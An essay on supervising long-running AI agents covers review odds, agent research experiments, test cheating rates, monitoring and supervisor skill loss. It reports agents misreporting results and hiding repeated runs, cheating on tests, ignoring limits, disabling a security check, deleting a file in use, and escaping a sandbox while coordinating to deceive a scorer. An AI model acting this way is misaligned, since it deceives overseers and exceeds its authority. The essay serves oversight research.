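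If people are right about this, a clean review at the end of a run is weak evidence that nothing serious went wrong. Suppose 5% of runs contain a serious failure, and the final review catches 30% of those failures. After a clean review, the chance that the run contains a serious failure is still 3.6%. If the review caught 90% of them, the chance would be 0.5%. When the shop's developer reads the finished code for the returns system, they will probably notice an ugly page but miss that the agent switched off a security check while testing and later switched it back on.

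The ratings are expectations, though, and nobody measured how often people miss these failures. People may also judge a failure more serious because it is hidden. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than did those who only thought it plausible. However, people can report only the failures they noticed, so a user whose agent secretly bypassed a security control would say that it had never happened to them.

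Reports of agents acting without asking were more than three times as common as reports of needless questions (276 against 81). One user complained that a human colleague "would pause and ask" before a risky step, but Copilot didn't. People seldom post about a needless question, which takes only a minute to answer, so these counts don't show how often each problem occurs. Survey participants gave needless questions an average severity of only 1.9. The reports are consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which agents often failed to notice that they lacked information.

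### How an early mistake spreads

Suppose the agent building the returns system decides on the first morning that every order has one delivery address. It designs the database to store one address per order, writes the label code to match, and tests the code on orders with one address. The tests pass, and the agent leaves a progress note for the next session saying that labels are finished. When a customer who sent gifts to three addresses wants to return them, the developer has to correct the database, the code, the tests and the note. The tests couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the agent based them on the same assumption.

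In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and those papers' authors graded the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

One question was how to detect when the data given to an AI model for tables has changed too much for the model to be reliable. The agent first tested six approaches on small datasets or with artificial changes to the data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then concluded that the model's internal workings contained no useful warning signal, and set out to write a paper arguing this.

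The agent had more than 100 hours left, but it never resumed the search for a method. It had AI reviewers read the draft, and ten rounds of review ended in "Weak Reject". After each round, it added qualifications or made smaller changes. It tried data with real changes only in a final set of experiments meant to support the conclusion it had already reached. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work, and gave the work 1 out of 6.

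This agent drew a wrong conclusion from weak tests, while the shop's agent started from a false assumption, but in both cases later work built on the mistake. The agent could have given the question to a subagent that had not seen the failed attempts. The task may also have pushed the agent towards a negative result, because it required a paper and gave the agent no option to report that it had found no answer.

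A person who looked at the evidence after 14 hours might have redirected the next 100 hours. Checking at that point is more useful than checking at fixed intervals, because some hours carry more risk than others. But nobody tried this here, and the person would have needed enough expertise to see that the tests were too weak.

### Good engineering, poor judgement

The second agent studied how to control the personalities that language models adopt. It planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Its paper scored 2 out of 6. The graders rejected both papers, though they found the literature reviews impressive and a few minor findings interesting.

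The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Judgement was the larger problem. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they also raised many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

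Both agents also ignored rules about how long to explore, wrote papers that exceeded the nine-page limit, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the first task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Like the first two agents, it ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new of substance.

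Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had done the work. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers released the reviews and the logs that they could make public, so that others can judge. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence of how agents fail in long runs than of what the best agents can do now.

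### When agents overstate their results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a research problem with a score to improve. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used to train AI) to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

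Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. That figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the permitted methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably learned about SDPO in training but still didn't match it, so thinking of the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

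Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping good scores. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like progress. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its own repeats out of its report. Both reports also presented existing ideas as newer than they were.

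A person who reads only the report would therefore overestimate the work. Finding this out requires checking the experiments, which uses up some of the time the long run saved. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found that their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch's agents had a score to beat.

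### What cheating rates mean for automatic checks

Tests, which the last section described as the clearest way to reduce review time, are less useful if an agent can pass them without doing the work. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results.

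The last column below shows what these rates could mean for a test that an honest agent passes 80% of the time, assuming that every cheating run passes and that honest passes are correct.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Passes that would come from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 56% |
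| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 68% |

By this estimate, a passed test from Astra is good evidence, but one from Gemini 3.8 Flash is more likely to be false than true. The estimate is rough because some cheating doesn't produce a false pass. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage did free it, but by deleting a file another team was still using.

Real tasks may also offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but a long run contains many tasks. If each of 100 tasks independently carried Astra's 0.8% risk, the agent would cheat at least once in 55% of runs. The exact order of the best models is also uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

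Cheating can greatly inflate a test score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Strict instructions against cheating, with a warning that cheaters would fail, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under such instructions.

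Keeping the final tests away from the agent should help more than asking it to be honest. If the agent can't see or edit them, it can't delete a failing test or write code that works only for the tested cases. But isolation can fail. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

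A second check can examine the record of the agent's actions rather than the result. Monitors that do this also miss some cheating, so UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats the cheating rates from its own monitor as lower bounds.

### How supervisors lose the understanding they need

When checks fail, a person has to take over, but someone who has left the work to an agent for weeks may no longer know enough to do so. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the rare, difficult cases, so the operator gets less practice while the remaining work demands more skill.

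An operator needs to know the current state of the plant as well as how to run it. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has had no such preparation. Similarly, a developer who returns to a 30-hour run may find good code but doesn't know its history.

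In a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people chose routes in a simulated navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. When the system failed, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help. The full-automation group had seen the relevant information but understood it less well. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less understanding, which suggests the main problem was that people had gone from deciding to watching.

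A recent experiment suggests the same is true of programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better on the quiz than those who had it write everything. The experiment shows that people can finish work without understanding it. It doesn't show how much they forget after months of supervising agents, because the assistant worked through chat rather than running alone for hours, and the quiz came soon after the task.

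Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) describes a related worry among the company's engineers that heavy use of Claude may weaken the skills they need to check its work. It calls this the "paradox of supervision." The worry is based on the engineers' own impressions, not measurements of skill.

Not following every run can still make sense. Suppose a developer who has kept up with a run needs 10 minutes to take over, while one who hasn't needs two hours. If one run in 20 needs a takeover, keeping up saves an average of 5.5 minutes per run. If better agents reduce this to one run in 100, keeping up saves only 1.1 minutes per run, so developers have less reason to do it. But a developer who hasn't kept up still needs two hours to take over, which could be far too long if the returns system is sending out wrong refunds.

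### Active monitoring, smaller deliverables and clearer reports

Endsley and Kiris's result suggests that supervisors should make decisions during a run instead of just watching it. The returns agent could show the developer its planned database design and ask them to choose between two ways to store addresses. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends displays that group an agent's actions under the user's goals, because with a chronological log the person has to work out what each action was for. It also suggests a trial run before risky work and screenshots or short videos afterwards. The study didn't test these ideas.

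Software can monitor agents more continuously than a person can. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which agents both exceeded their authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the collection includes only incidents that someone discovered.

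Monitors can also enforce limits that an agent may forget. For example, if an agent is supposed to stop after two hours without progress, the harness can measure the time and stop the run itself. In the survey, the most common long-term response to a failure was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures people proposed, but this may not help much when an agent already ignores instructions.

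Smaller deliverables give people an earlier chance to correct a mistake. The agent in the table-data study could have returned one page after its exploration, listing the six approaches and the evidence against each. An expert could have read that in a few minutes and asked for a better test. One survey participant similarly allows no code until the design is settled and requires approval before the task grows. Each extra deliverable adds a fixed amount of review, so they are best placed where a decision determines much of the later work. Smaller deliverables should also help the person keep up, although the size of that benefit is unknown.

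The doubts in an agent's report tell the developer where to look first, but too many make the report hard to read. David Africa, who graded the paper on personalities, called it "dense and heavily hedged". Its many qualifications made it harder to see what the agent had done. A more useful report would begin with the two or three assumptions most likely to change the result if wrong, along with how the agent tested each one.

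As with progress notes, software should fill in whatever facts it can record. In Epoch's experiment, a list of every training run and its score would have shown readers that the agents had reported the best of many attempts.
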